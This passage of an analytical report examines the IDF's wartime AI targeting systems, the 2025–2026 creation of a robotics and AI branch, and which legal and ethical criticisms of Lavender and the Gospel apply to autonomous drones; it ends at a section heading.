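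An Israeli source replied that AI can make a good intelligence officer better and reduce collateral damage, but that it will also help an officer who only wants more targets and cares less about who gets hurt to produce them. This is close to what the Gaza witnesses said, and it puts the responsibility on the officer and the orders. Israeli officials told Egozi that their systems only make recommendations and that commanders keep the final authority. The IDF had said much the same about Gaza, where it called its information systems "merely tools". Neither the source's reply nor the officials' addresses the park or how long officers spent on a target in Iran.

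### How the wars differed from Gaza

Israel attacked far fewer targets a day in Iran than at the start of the war in Gaza. ProPublica's sources said the air force hit more than a thousand targets over 11 days in June 2025. An opinion article in the Kurdish outlet Rudaw gives separate Israeli and American totals for 2026, up to a ceasefire on 8 April.

| Campaign | Attacker | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
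|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 7 October to 2 November 2023 | Israel | more than 12,000 | 27 | 444 |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel | more than 1,000 | 11 | 91 |
| Iran, 28 February to 8 April 2026 | Israel | more than 4,000 | 40 | 100 |
| Iran, 28 February to 8 April 2026 | United States | more than 13,000 | 40 | 325 |

Distance explains much of the gap. Israeli jets needed about two hours to reach Tehran but only minutes to reach Gaza, so each aircraft could make fewer attacks in Iran. The militaries may also count targets differently, since one large base can be counted as one target or dozens.

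Israel was also better prepared for Iran than it had been for Gaza. According to the account cited by Ben Daniel, the IDF had fewer approved targets in the first days of the Gaza war than Netanyahu demanded. The Economist reported that for the 2026 war, Israeli planners astonished their American counterparts by arriving with thousands of Iranian targets and the munitions needed for each. Military Intelligence had time to examine these targets before the war began, so officers in that war were probably under less pressure to approve whatever the software produced. However, nobody has published testimony from them to compare with the soldiers' accounts of Gaza.

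A state's military targets are also easier to identify. Iran's bases and launchers are large and often visible from the air, and its generals hold public posts, so Israel did not need a score to identify them as military commanders. Finding a general at a given hour was harder, and software that tracks people is better suited to that task than to deciding who is a fighter.

Yet Israel again attacked people in their homes. In June 2025 it mapped the bedrooms of 11 nuclear scientists and killed them all with missiles. Khamenei died among family members at his residence, and the wife and daughter of his son Mojtaba reportedly died in the same attack. Correctly identifying a target did not protect the target's relatives in Tehran or in Gaza. Better tracking also cannot determine whether a scientist is a lawful target. Ariel Levite, an Israeli security expert at the Carnegie Endowment, worries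 that Israel's skill at such killings has turned them from an occasional necessity into a strategy and widened the range of people it is willing to target.

In both Lebanon and Iran, the IDF faced an enemy whose unmanned weapons could do it serious harm. Hamas also had drones, but never enough to make Israeli units in Gaza move mainly at night. Kochav said an air defence operator facing a thousand rockets or a swarm of 2,000 drones cannot make full use of the incoming data without AI. This is a stronger argument for automation than the demand for more targets in Gaza, because the attacker sets the pace and people on the defender's side can die if a decision is slow. In December 2026 Zamir warned that AI was helping Israel's enemies to narrow the technological gap. Hezbollah had already narrowed it in southern Lebanon without AI, using camera drones controlled through glass fibre by pilots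 with a few weeks of training.

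## The organisational steps to the new branch, 2025 to 2026

Eyal Zamir was trying to build an organisation for AI and robotics seven and a half months before the Hamas attack that began the war. On 23 February 2023, soon after he became director general of the Defense Ministry, the ministry announced a directorate for AI, robotics and autonomous technology (*New IMoD Directorate will be Established to Lead Israel's Revolution in AI*, 2023). That May he told the Herzliya Conference, an Israeli security gathering, that he wanted to turn Israel into "an AI powerhouse" and would significantly increase the ministry's research budget (*IMOD Director General, MG (res) Eyal Zamir's Remarks*, 2023).

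### The AI and Autonomy Administration

The directorate opened as the AI and Autonomy Administration 22 months after the ministry announced it. Zamir inaugurated it on 31 December 2024, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025). It leads research and development for all the service arms but does not command troops. Military technology units, universities, arms manufacturers and start-ups were all developing AI and autonomous systems separately, and the ministry wanted to bring them together. Danny Gold, the ministry's head of research, said the main goal was Israeli "supremacy" in both fields, according to CTech's *Israel will deploy units combining human fighters with autonomous tools*.

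Zamir said at the opening that he had recognised the need for such a body when he took office two years earlier. He promised fewer casualties, faster operations and better use of resources, but did not name a battle or wartime failure that had persuaded him.

The war made these benefits more valuable. *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research* (Greenberg, 2025, Defense News) reported that the IDF had counted 891 soldiers killed and about 5,570 injured by 2 January 2025. The IDF had also called up roughly 360,000 reservists, and a third of them had served more than 150 days, which adds up to at least 18 million days of service. Greenberg wrote that officials hoped the new office would reduce the people and money needed to fight. The war may therefore have helped Zamir get the Administration opened, but it cannot explain why he first wanted it.

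The ministry also completed contracts worth about $40 million with Elbit Systems in December 2024 for drones and autonomous systems, Janes reported. The contracts probably included small drones that work with Elbit's Legion-X system.

Zamir, who had set up the Administration for the military, became chief of staff on 5 March 2025, as the ministry announced in *Defense Minister Katz Congratulates Lt. Gen. Eyal Zamir on Appointment*.

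### Hoshen: a priority without its own organisation

On 12 January 2026 Zamir presented Hoshen, the IDF's force-building plan for 2026 to 2030. Levaton reported in *Zamir unveils multi-year plan for reinvigorating IDF after two years of war* that the government told the IDF to plan on 350 billion shekels ($111 billion) over ten years. The plan has 12 main efforts, each under a team led by a major general. Zitun reported in *IDF plans postwar future amid US aid cut fears and election uncertainty* that one effort is robotics and autonomous technologies, and another combines AI with information systems and operational innovation.

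The plan was a response to worn-out soldiers, low munitions and the IDF's expectation of more surprise wars. Its planners drew on the investigations of 7 October, the debriefings after the June 2025 war with Iran, and the experience of officers who had led brigades and divisions in Gaza and Lebanon. The lesson they stated most clearly was that Israel needed to fortify its borders. The accounts of the plan mention no particular battle or failure as a reason for including robotics.

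They do describe how the robots would work. The Jerusalem Post reported in January that the IDF wanted many more robots at sea, in the air and on land, sometimes working with soldiers and sometimes independently. Zamir described the new branch's machines in almost the same way eight months later, so he had decided how to use robots before he announced who would be in charge of them.

The January plan apparently did not include a separate branch for them. Israel Hayom's *IDF unveils plan to prepare for future wars* says that the IDF had decided it needed to change its organisation for space, but lists robotics only as one of the plan's subjects.

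Similar multi-year plans had repeatedly collapsed over the previous 15 years because of budget disputes, elections or fighting. Zitun reported that the IDF expected to carry out some parts of Hoshen, including changes to its force structure, without a new annual budget. This favours steps like creating a branch, because Zamir could appoint a commander and transfer existing units before he had the money for thousands of robots. The branch could therefore exist formally for some time without much new equipment.

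Hoshen was due to start on 1 April, subject to the security situation. By then Israel was at war with Iran and with Hezbollah.

### The AI division

The IDF's communications and cyber defence directorate, which runs the military's computer networks, set up its own AI division some time between the June 2025 war and May 2026. Ynetnews' *IDF reveals new 'AI brigade' that will 'turn one tank into 100'* identifies the division as Bina, Hebrew for "intelligence" in the sense of understanding, and its commander as Brig. Gen. B. The units involved include Mamram, the IDF's main computing centre, and the software units Matzpen and Shahar.

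Egozi traces the division to the wars in Gaza and with Iran, and says that it too was a response to scattered work. He says commanders learned from these wars that reservists from Israel's technology companies could solve problems in days that regular units had struggled with for months, so the division has a unit made up largely of reservists. Without it, many of these engineers would go back to their companies between wars and the IDF would lose their help.

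One of the wartime tools now in the division's area of work transcribes radio traffic from tanks, aircraft and submarines in real time, Israel National News reported. A commander can read what several crews have said instead of trying to listen to them all. The technology resembles what Unit 8200 uses on intercepted Palestinian calls, but if the software gets a tank commander's words wrong, another officer can call back and ask.

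The same reorganisation created a division for the electromagnetic spectrum, the radio frequencies that armies use to communicate and to jam each other's signals. The Times of Israel's *Focusing on AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate* reports that the division is meant partly to counter drones, though jamming does not work against fibre-optic drones.

In May 2026 the directorate added Alumot, a unit of combat soldiers, technologists and AI experts that develops tools for processing intelligence and delivering it to troops. JNS's *IDF establishes AI unit to preserve information advantage on the battlefield* quotes the directorate's commander, Maj. Gen. Aviad Dagan, as saying that combining fighters with advanced technology had "enabled many of the achievements of the war". This is the most direct case of an officer citing wartime success as a reason for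 a new AI body. The IDF also said it had to keep its information advantage in a "learning competition" with its enemies, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### From a corps to an arm

On 29 June 2026 Walla reported Zamir's statement that the IDF would form a robotics and drone corps. The Hebrew word was *hel*, "corps".

On 8 July he told graduates of the National Security College that the IDF would soon finalise a General Staff structure for robotics, drones and AI. He wanted the IDF to lead the world in unmanned systems for defence and attack. According to JNS (2026), he said this shift was due in large part to the lessons of 7 October and the thousand days of war since.

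By early August the plan was for an arm rather than a corps. Walla reported on a classified discussion of the IDF's future forces, and its headline referred to Zamir's "robots arm". The headline used the word *zroa* ("arm"), which Zamir later used in Haifa. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the August plans, Zamir thought the IDF should establish an autonomous systems branch. Robots would be introduced in the air and on land first, and in the navy later.

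The change from *hel* to *zroa* in ten weeks could mean that Zamir's ambitions grew over the summer. It could also be loose wording, since Israelis also call the air force and navy *hel*. Zamir said he had made the decision in the week before his September speech, but the August report makes it unlikely that he first thought of an arm that week.

The same August plan included new divisions and brigades, more reservists and more fighter jets. Zamir had also sped up the production of tanks and armoured carriers. He decided to keep and expand the Multidimensional Unit, an experimental force from before the war that combines infantry with advanced weapons. Janes reported that in the unit's first exercise, soldiers practised storming a building with an unmanned ground vehicle, using methods they had developed with the air force, Military Intelligence and cyber units. The idea of mixed teams of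 soldiers and machines therefore predates the war and Zamir's time as chief of staff.

JNS reported that Zamir called the change "a once-in-a-generation transformation" in the September announcement. The announcement listed operational effectiveness and saving lives as benefits but mentioned no specific lesson from Gaza, Lebanon or Iran.

### After the announcement

On 19 October Zamir chaired a meeting on senior appointments, at which a brigadier general known only as Y. was chosen to head the new robotics *hativa* in the Depth Command. Ben Kimon reported that the *hativa* was meant to bring together the command's robotics work, and that the defence minister still had to approve the appointments.

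This *hativa*, which the English-language press calls the robotics brigade, is probably a staff division that plans and develops robots, not a force that takes them into battle. The two officers appointed under Y. are to head departments, whereas a fighting brigade would have battalions. The space *hativa* that the IDF announced at the same time is also a planning and development body, according to Ben Kimon's English article.

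On 2 November Zamir gathered the General Staff and the brigade commanders at the IDF's new technology campus in Be'er Sheva for a forum on AI. They saw how AI could help analyse information, speed up decisions and support attack and defence. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *הרמטכ"ל על הטמעת ה-AI בצבא* that Zamir told them commanders who could not make full use of technology would fail in their missions. A brigade commander who doesn't understand a tool may ignore it or trust it too much, and the forum addressed this problem, which a new headquarters cannot solve alone.

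A week later Zamir decided to create two "detection and strike" battalions, Alon in the Golani infantry brigade and Nofech in the Nahal brigade. They will specialise in drones, robotics, surveillance and precision weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to form specialized infantry battalions within Golani, Nahal brigades*. The stated purpose was to enlarge the ground forces. If the plan goes ahead, some of the IDF's most specialised drone operators will belong to infantry brigades rather than the new branch.

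On 2 December Zamir warned a defence technology conference at Tel Aviv University that AI was letting Israel's enemies close technology gaps "which took us decades to establish", in the words of The Jerusalem Post. He said that Israel needed a military that was both large and smart, and that he had already announced new branches for AI, robotics and space.

### Has the branch opened, and who runs it?

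No outlet had reported the branch's inauguration by 5 December 2026. Zamir had promised that it would be inaugurated during Hanukkah, which had begun only the evening before, so it was not yet overdue. The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION* reported in November that the IDF "has set up" the branch, but this was either premature or referred only to the decision to create it. A month later, Sky News Arabia's report on the Tel Aviv speech still described efforts to establish it.

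The IDF had not publicly named a commander either. Brig. Gen. Y., who serves in the Depth Command, may be too junior for the post, since major generals lead the existing arms. The table shows how many bodies now share the work.

| Body | Where it sits | Head | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Autonomy Administration | Defense Ministry | Yaron Sarig | Open since the turn of 2025 |
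| AI division | Communications and cyber defence directorate | Brig. Gen. B. | Working; added Alumot in May 2026 |
| New branch | Announced as an arm | Not public | No reported inauguration |
| Robotics brigade | Depth Command | Brig. Gen. Y. | Head chosen in October, subject to approval |
| Counter-drone corps | Ground forces | Not public | In preparation |
| Detection and strike battalions | Golani and Nahal brigades | Not public | Decided in November |

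The Yeshiva World's report on the Be'er Sheva forum lists the branch and the AI division as separate parts of one reform, so the branch apparently does not replace the division. It would be sensible for the branch to handle the software inside robots, such as navigation and image recognition, and for the division to run the computing that all the arms share. But neither Zamir nor the directorate has publicly described such an arrangement.

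The branch's relationship with the robotics brigade is even less clear. The brigade could be the nucleus of the branch, with the Depth Command as host until the branch is ready. It could also be a customer that tells the branch which robots it needs for missions in a country like Iran, or a competitor for the same engineers. The use of quadcopters inside Iran in June 2025 would give the Depth Command a good reason to want its own specialists, although the Mossad was largely responsible for those drones.

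The founders of the Administration, the AI division and the robotics brigade all wanted to bring scattered work together, but their successive reforms have produced several centres instead of one. That may be reasonable, since a ministry that buys robots and a battalion that fights with them have different jobs. But unless Zamir gives the branch clear authority over the others, an infantry commander who needs a new drone may still have to deal with several offices.

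### The reasons officials gave

Zamir's July speech is the clearest official statement that the war led to the branch, but "the lessons of 7 October" is a very broad reason. It could refer to the Hamas drones used in the attack, the small number of soldiers on the border that morning or the IDF's lack of cheap drones when it entered Gaza. These lessons would justify different changes, such as buying more drones to fix the shortage, or perhaps installing automatic sensors and guns along a thinly guarded border.

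Other official reasons do not depend on the war. Any chief of staff could say that the battlefield is changing and that his army must lead the world. The promises to save lives and make operations more effective are also general, though they meant more to an army that had lost hundreds of soldiers.

Some statements came too late to be strong evidence of why Zamir made his decision. His warning about enemies and AI came three months after the announcement. At the same conference, the Defense Ministry's director general, Amir Baram, said that Israel had used up some of its surprises "during these three years of war" and had to invent many new ones. The Jerusalem Post's *Baram predicts robots will lead all wars, Israel eyes space, autonomous weapons* reports his prediction that robots could lead all wars within a decade. Baram's argument about surprises has an earlier source in Hoshen, which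 included a team for "technological surprises" in January. The argument explains investment in secret new weapons well, but not why the IDF needs a separate arm to operate them.

Maj. Gen. Hidai Zilberman, who heads the IDF's planning directorate and leads Hoshen, took a more cautious view on 3 December. He said that the military had to be ready to fight now while also restoring worn-out forces and building an army for the next five to ten years. Ben Kimon quoted him as saying that the challenge was "to learn from the past without becoming its prisoners". He was speaking about the IDF's forces in general, but his warning suggests that the branch is not purely a response to the last war.

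### What the order of events suggests

The announcements of 2023 are strong evidence that Zamir's interest in AI and robotics did not come from the war. But they do not show that he already wanted a fourth arm, because the directorate he planned then was a research and purchasing office in a civilian ministry, not a new service to operate robots.

Between January and June 2026 Zamir went from making robotics a priority to announcing a corps. During those months Israel fought Iran for 40 days, and Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones began killing Israeli soldiers. The drones probably only made the subject more urgent, rather than deciding the matter, since the counter-drone corps is to be under the ground forces and not the branch.

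The planning schedule could also explain the timing. The robotics team had to finish its part of Hoshen in the spring, and after a major general had spent several months studying how the army should use robots, a recommendation to create a robotics organisation would not be surprising. In that case, the June announcement might have come at about the same time without the attacks in Lebanon. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing what the team had recommended before March.

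Zamir's own career is also part of the explanation, since a chief of staff with other interests might have drawn different conclusions from the same war. His predecessor, Herzi Halevi, led the IDF through the first 17 months of the war and did not create such a branch, although the IDF was already using AI and small drones in Gaza. The comparison is imperfect because, as The Jerusalem Post notes, the war prevented Halevi from carrying out his own multi-year plan. Still, Zamir had already set up one organisation for AI and autonomy, and he announced a second 18 months after taking command.

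The army's need to improvise during the war seems to explain the separate organisation better than success or failure in battle alone. The machines were useful enough that the IDF wanted many more, but soldiers in Gaza had depended on donated drones and hastily converted armoured carriers. An arm with a budget, a training school and responsibility for supply would address that problem directly. This is an inference, because in Haifa Zamir did not blame improvisation, but he would have had less reason to change the system if the existing arms had supplied the drones well.

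### Soldiers, money and Ukraine

Outside observers have offered further explanations, the most plausible of which is a shortage of soldiers. Greenberg reports that officials gave this explanation for the Administration. Exhausted personnel are also first among Hoshen's 12 efforts, and Zamir warned about the size of the army in July.

But Zamir is also enlarging the army. He wants new brigades, more reservists and more tanks, and the new drone battalions will need soldiers too. In the short term he seems to want robots in addition to people, perhaps because he doubts he can recruit enough soldiers. The shortage is a good reason to buy machines that let each soldier guard more ground, but it is an equally good reason to give them to the ground forces instead of a new branch.

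Possible cuts in American aid affect how Israel pays for weapons. The United States committed $38 billion for 2018 to 2028, or $3.8 billion a year. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in January 2026 that he intended to phase out the aid within a decade, Zitun reported. The 350 billion shekels for Hoshen, which exclude American aid, come to about $11 billion a year. Half of the Hoshen money is meant for new technology and for making Israel less dependent on foreign weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post.

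This helps companies such as Elbit, because Israel can buy their drones with shekels, while it has long used American aid to buy American jets. It also gives the IDF a reason to prefer weapons that a foreign government cannot withhold, as the United States did with heavy bombs and bulldozers. But the IDF could buy Israeli products without a new branch, and Zamir still plans to buy fighter jets. The aid question therefore helps explain the funding for robotics more than the creation of the branch.

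The closest foreign model is Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered its creation in February 2024, two and a half years before Zamir announced a branch with a similar name. Israeli officers certainly knew about it, but none of the Israeli officials who explained these reforms cited Ukraine as the model, and the IDF was slow to adopt other Ukrainian methods, such as protective nets. Ukraine's example may have made a separate branch easier to propose. Zamir's plans since 2023 better explain why the Israeli branch has AI in its name.

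The war was probably necessary for a branch of this rank to appear in 2026, but it was not the origin of the idea. Without the war, Zamir would very likely still have opened the Administration, which the ministry had already announced, and the IDF would have kept experimenting with robots. The General Staff would have been much less likely to accept a fourth arm so soon without years of experience with drones in Gaza, a growing threat from enemy drones and a large budget for rebuilding. Among the wartime causes, the evidence is strongest for the usefulness of machines that the IDF had to acquire in a hurry, followed by the shortage of soldiers and then Hezbollah's drones, which may have affected the branch's timing more than its design.

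### Which wartime systems the branch might take over

Ground robots are the most obvious candidates for the new branch. Unmanned bulldozers, supply vehicles and tunnel robots fit Zamir's description, as does software that lets one operator control several machines. New unmanned boats also fit, since Zamir said the navy would receive autonomous equipment from the branch. Armoured carriers packed with explosives can be remote-controlled, but they are less certain candidates because combat engineers might keep them as a demolition tool.

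Small drones will probably stay with infantry units, even if the branch chooses the models and trains instructors. A platoon that needs to look into a building cannot wait for another headquarters to send a drone, and the new battalions in Golani and Nahal also suggest that the drones will stay with the infantry. After a drone exploded in September and killed two reservists, the commander of the ground forces stopped the use of attack drones. If the branch's commander could give that order next time, it would be a sign that real authority had moved to the branch.

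It is harder to say whether the branch will take over larger drones, such as the Hermes 450, from the air force. Taking them would give the branch experienced crews and a combat role from the start, but it would weaken the air force. The Jewish Chronicle's *Robotics wars* (2026) reports that the branch will oversee the "deployment" of robots as well as their development. But Zamir's speech was mostly about building capabilities, so that report is not enough to conclude that the air force will hand over its drones.

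The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? appear to be staying with Military Intelligence, along with Unit 8200's archive of calls and its language model. Zamir promised robots at sea, on land and in the air, and no official has announced a transfer of targeting software. These tools depend on intercepted calls and other secret material that Military Intelligence collects. Moving the software to the branch would mean either moving some of the analysts too or giving the branch access to that material.

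The Jerusalem Post reported in November that Military Intelligence's Unit 9900 flies drones to gather intelligence, and that Military Intelligence would probably help write the counter-drone corps's methods and choose its equipment. Fire Factory, which plans air raids on approved targets, could stay with the air force. It could also move closer to the AI division, since the officer who described it to the press came from the IDF's information technology side.

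Some wartime software falls on both sides of this line. In June 2026, *המסמכים נחשפים* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, described internal documents about AI in the IDF's drone operations in Gaza and Lebanon. It named a "flying server" called SITS and a system called WAPS. The article said such systems analyse intelligence in real time, manage fleets of drones in the air and keep adding to a target bank. The IDF replied that the technology was an aid and did not replace human judgement.

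A drone with this software could film a street, recognise a vehicle and propose it as a target in one flight. If the branch runs the drones and Military Intelligence runs the target bank, officers will have to decide which of the two organisations checks the proposal before anyone fires.

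## Which criticisms of the wartime systems apply to the new branch

An officer who orders an attack has the same legal duties whether the target came from a Unit 8200 program, a drone's camera or another soldier. Most critics of the Gospel and Lavender argue that the IDF neglected those duties, so the law is a good starting point for deciding which of their objections also apply to robots.

### The law of targeting

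| Duty | What it means | Does it bind Israel? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only military objectives, fighters and civilians who are taking part in the fighting | Yes, as custom |
| Presumption of civilian status | If in doubt, treat a person as a civilian | Yes, but states disagree about how much doubt is enough |
| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm | Yes, as custom |
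| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Yes, as custom |
| Weapons review | Before adopting a new weapon, determine whether its use would break the law | Uncertain, because lawyers disagree about whether this treaty rule is also custom |

These rules are written down in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Israel ratified the Conventions in 1951 but never joined the Protocol. Most of the rules still bind Israel as customary law, meaning rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Human Rights Watch's 2024 analysis of the Gaza software described distinction and feasible precautions as rules of both treaty and customary law.

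The duty to review new weapons matters more for the new branch than it did for Lavender. Article 36 of the Protocol, which El Johari quotes in *Israel's use of Military AI-systems in the occupied territories of Palestine*, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". It also covers new methods of warfare, and El Johari argues that Lavender deserves the same scrutiny because its recommendations shape attacks. Human Rights Watch does not class the Gaza software as weapons, but loitering munitions and drones with guns clearly are weapons.

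Israel may still not be obliged to carry out such reviews. Turkey, which like Israel has not joined the Protocol, told a UN meeting in September 2026 that each state reviews weapons only according to its own obligations (automatic UN transcript). States that review their weapons need not share the results, so outsiders may never learn what the IDF tested.

A remote-controlled drone is fairly easy to review. Testers can measure on a range how accurately it drops a grenade, and a soldier judges the target. If the machine selects targets itself, testers also have to find out how often it mistakes a civilian for a fighter on a real street. According to El Johari, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, told a British parliamentary inquiry that he was not sure how to design tests that fully represent the difficult judgements of war. A review can also go out of date,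 because a munition may behave differently after its makers retrain the software. The legal scholars Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders therefore want states to repeat the review throughout a system's life.

Militaries are adopting AI faster than they can test it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in June. The organisation objects to trying out systems on real people and warns that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Israel's Defense Ministry has collected tens of thousands of hours of drone data from the recent fighting, but a program trained to recognise rocket launchers among Gaza's ruins might be worse at recognising them in a Lebanese orchard.

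The branch could also improve testing. The infantry companies that flew donated camera drones in 2023 probably didn't have time to test them properly, but an organisation that chooses drones for the whole army could require testing before issuing them.

### Judging a target in seconds

The complaint that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender does not apply directly to a soldier who flies one drone, because the soldier has a live picture and can often wait. The testimony from Rafah describes a different problem. Pilots there had time to look, but their unit treated crossing an unmarked line as a reason to kill.

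An operator who directs many drones is again short of time, because each extra drone brings more alerts. Human Rights Watch wants militaries to keep the speed and scale of decisions within what users can mentally handle. The IDF could apply that to a swarm by limiting the number of drones per operator, or by making every drone hold its fire until the operator has dealt with the previous alert.

When a machine acts alone, nobody reviews the individual target, so the officer has to make the whole judgement before launch. Sometimes the officer can largely do this, for example when sending a radar-homing munition into an area with one air defence battery and no other radar. But telling a drone to attack armed men in a city does not settle whether each man should be attacked, because an armed man may be a policeman or a guard on an aid convoy.

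El Johari points out that attackers must also stop if it becomes clear that the target is not military or has special protection. A pilot who sees a man drop his rifle and raise his hands can turn the drone away. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise the surrender itself, or the IDF would have to use it only against things that cannot surrender, such as incoming drones.

The evidence on whether people defer to machines is mixed. Yahli Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially if the strike would harm many civilians. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed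 information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

In the experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, the volunteers who deferred to a robot had seen each image only briefly. People may rely on a machine when they have barely glimpsed a target but distrust it when they have time to consider its proposal, which would be consistent with both results. An operator with 20 drones would be closer to the first situation. Distrust also helps only if the operator is free to act on it, and the officer called B. said his protocol required him to check only the target's sex.

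### One fault in many machines

Lavender's developers reportedly labelled some civil defence workers as Hamas members, a mistake that the system could then repeat across the whole population. Image recognition in drones can fail in a similar way. Human pilots also misidentify people and vehicles, but they don't all make the same mistake at once, whereas an entire fleet of drones may run the same program and repeat its errors.

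Suppose that a program mistakes one water tanker in 200 for a rocket launcher. If 40 drones each film 50 tankers a day, the program will raise about ten false alarms a day. The IDF would bomb one tanker if operators rejected nine of those alarms, but ten if the drones attacked without human approval, and about ten more the next day unless someone noticed the error.

Shared software also makes a fault easier to correct once someone has found it. Engineers can update every drone, and a commander can ground them all in the meantime. But by its officers' account, the IDF rarely tried to count the civilians it killed, so it might never learn that it had bombed a water tanker.

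### More strikes because each one is easier

Shereshevsky considers the pace of target production a more serious danger than automation bias. The law of war forbids some attacks, but it never requires an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have left many lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike them all. Software that produces far more targets removes that last limit. An army could then destroy much more than before without any single strike being illegal.

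Shereshevsky, who developed this argument with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University, illustrates it with a human team that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 180 times as many. The argument is theoretical and does not depend on the exact number, so the tenfold gain that the IDF's figures suggest is enough for it.

Cheap drones weaken restraint in the same way, even without AI. In Gaza, an infantry company could attack with a grenade-dropping drone without needing a jet or approval from a strike command centre. If Zamir's branch gives the IDF many more armed machines, this criticism will apply to it at least as strongly as to the Gospel. Machines that attack on their own would also remove the need for pilots, the main remaining limit on how many strikes an army can make with cheap drones.

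Human Rights Watch also argues that an army that chooses a method that leaves too little time for precautions cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This applies strongly to the hurried checks of Lavender's names, because the IDF's own commanders were demanding more targets. It applies much less to an automatic cannon that shoots at Hezbollah's drones, since Hezbollah decides when they arrive. A drone patrolling the Yellow Line for people on foot is closer to the Lavender case, because it can usually keep watching them while an operator finds out who they are.

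### Explaining a death afterwards

In its briefing, Human Rights Watch lists several reasons a system can be hard to explain. Engineers may be unable to trace how the software reached a result, or users may not know what data went into it. The military may also classify the records or never make any.

The technical obstacles to investigating an attack hardly matter when a soldier flies the drone by joystick, because the video shows what the pilot saw and the pilot can say why he attacked. In Rafah, the IDF could have compared such footage with the battalion reports that described everyone killed as a terrorist. For these drones, the criticism that nobody can investigate the decision therefore applies mainly to the IDF's willingness to investigate.

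An investigation becomes more technical if the machine chooses the target. A recording might show a man carrying a pipe, and a log might show that the program had identified it as a rifle with 93 per cent confidence. Investigators might still not know why the confidence was so high, and without knowing that, they couldn't predict when the program would make the same mistake again.

They might also struggle to find anyone to hold responsible. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* lists as candidates the commander who authorised the weapon, the soldier who configured its mission and possibly the company that wrote the software. A Reuters report in Al-Monitor (2026) describes a supposed gap in the law, which places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines. Israel as a state would still be responsible for what its weapons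 did, which narrows the gap. Individual guilt would be harder to establish, because an officer who neither wanted nor expected the mistake may have committed no crime.

The criticism of secrecy also applies to the new branch. The IDF has not published how often analysts reject the Gospel's suggestions or when the branch's machines may open fire. Outsiders can learn more about a drone than about Lavender, because a drone leaves bullets, wreckage and witnesses, while nobody in Gaza could see the score Lavender gave them. But witnesses cannot tell whether a soldier or a program decided to shoot, so outsiders will depend more on the IDF for that information as machines make more of the decisions.

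### What concerns only the intelligence software

The objections to mass surveillance do not apply to most robots. Human Rights Watch argues that Israel gathered Palestinians' personal data in ways that violate the right to privacy, and that Lavender casts suspicion on people the law presumes to be civilians. The organisation also fears that the training data reflect Israel's broad definitions of terrorism. In the West Bank, for example, the military has banned Palestinian human rights groups as terrorist organisations. An unmanned bulldozer does not need personal data such as chat histories, and Military Intelligence appears to be keeping the programs that do.

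These objections would apply to the new branch if its drones used facial recognition to search for people on a Military Intelligence list. A drone might then find the man it was searching for, even though he should never have been on the list. The branch would also need a way to remove a name from every drone when an analyst corrects the list, or the drones could keep searching for a man whom Military Intelligence had cleared.

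### Did AI cause Gaza's civilian toll?

Some critics blame the software for the number of civilians killed in Gaza, and others blame the rules that let officers endanger so many people in each strike. Fighters listed as dead in the IDF's casualty database by May 2025 made up about 17 per cent of the deaths counted in Gaza, though the IDF disputes the figures. Even if the database had missed half of the fighters killed, about two thirds of the dead would not have been fighters.

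A high civilian share of the dead could result from attacking the wrong people or from attacking the right people at home with their families, so the share alone does not establish the cause. Suppose 100 strikes on houses each kill the person on the list and five civilians. If the list is right 90 per cent of the time, 90 fighters and 510 civilians die, so fighters make up 15 per cent of the dead.

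| Change | Strikes | Fighters killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 510 |
| A perfect list, with no strikes on wrongly listed people | 90 | 90 | 450 |
| One other person killed per strike instead of five | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Three times as many targets | 300 | 270 | 1,530 |

Removing every error from the list would save 60 civilians, while a stricter rule that limited bystander deaths to one per strike would save 400. Permissive rules therefore matter much more than a 10 per cent error rate. But software can also multiply the number of strikes, and each additional strike under the same rules is just as deadly. Real strikes varied far more than this, and many people died in attacks that did not involve Lavender.

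The IDF loosened its rules about two weeks before it reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking them, which also suggests that the rules mattered more than the AI. Grenade-dropping drones and armored personnel carriers full of explosives later did great harm with little or no AI.

AI probably still made the bombing worse. The prime minister wanted more targets than the IDF had approved, so any tool that sped up target production removed a limit on the bombing. Shereshevsky leaves open whether a state in such a bitter urban war would have destroyed much less without these systems, or would have kept attacking as fast as people could find targets. The first weeks in Gaza suggest that Israel would have attacked on a very large scale anyway, though perhaps not for as long.

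He and Shany propose changing the law to deal with both causes. When software has helped to choose a target, officers would have to presume that a strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Alternatively, the law could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. The IDF's wartime limits instead let mid-ranking officers approve any strike below the limit without asking a superior. Shereshevsky admits that states would struggle to define a high-value target and that an armed group might respond by hiding among even more civilians.

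For the new branch, the orders on when to open fire matter more than the quality of its AI. A grenade from a drone usually endangers fewer people than a bomb on a house, so each attack could kill fewer people. But a larger drone fleet operating under the orders that soldiers described in Rafah could kill many more people in total.

### The case for the machines

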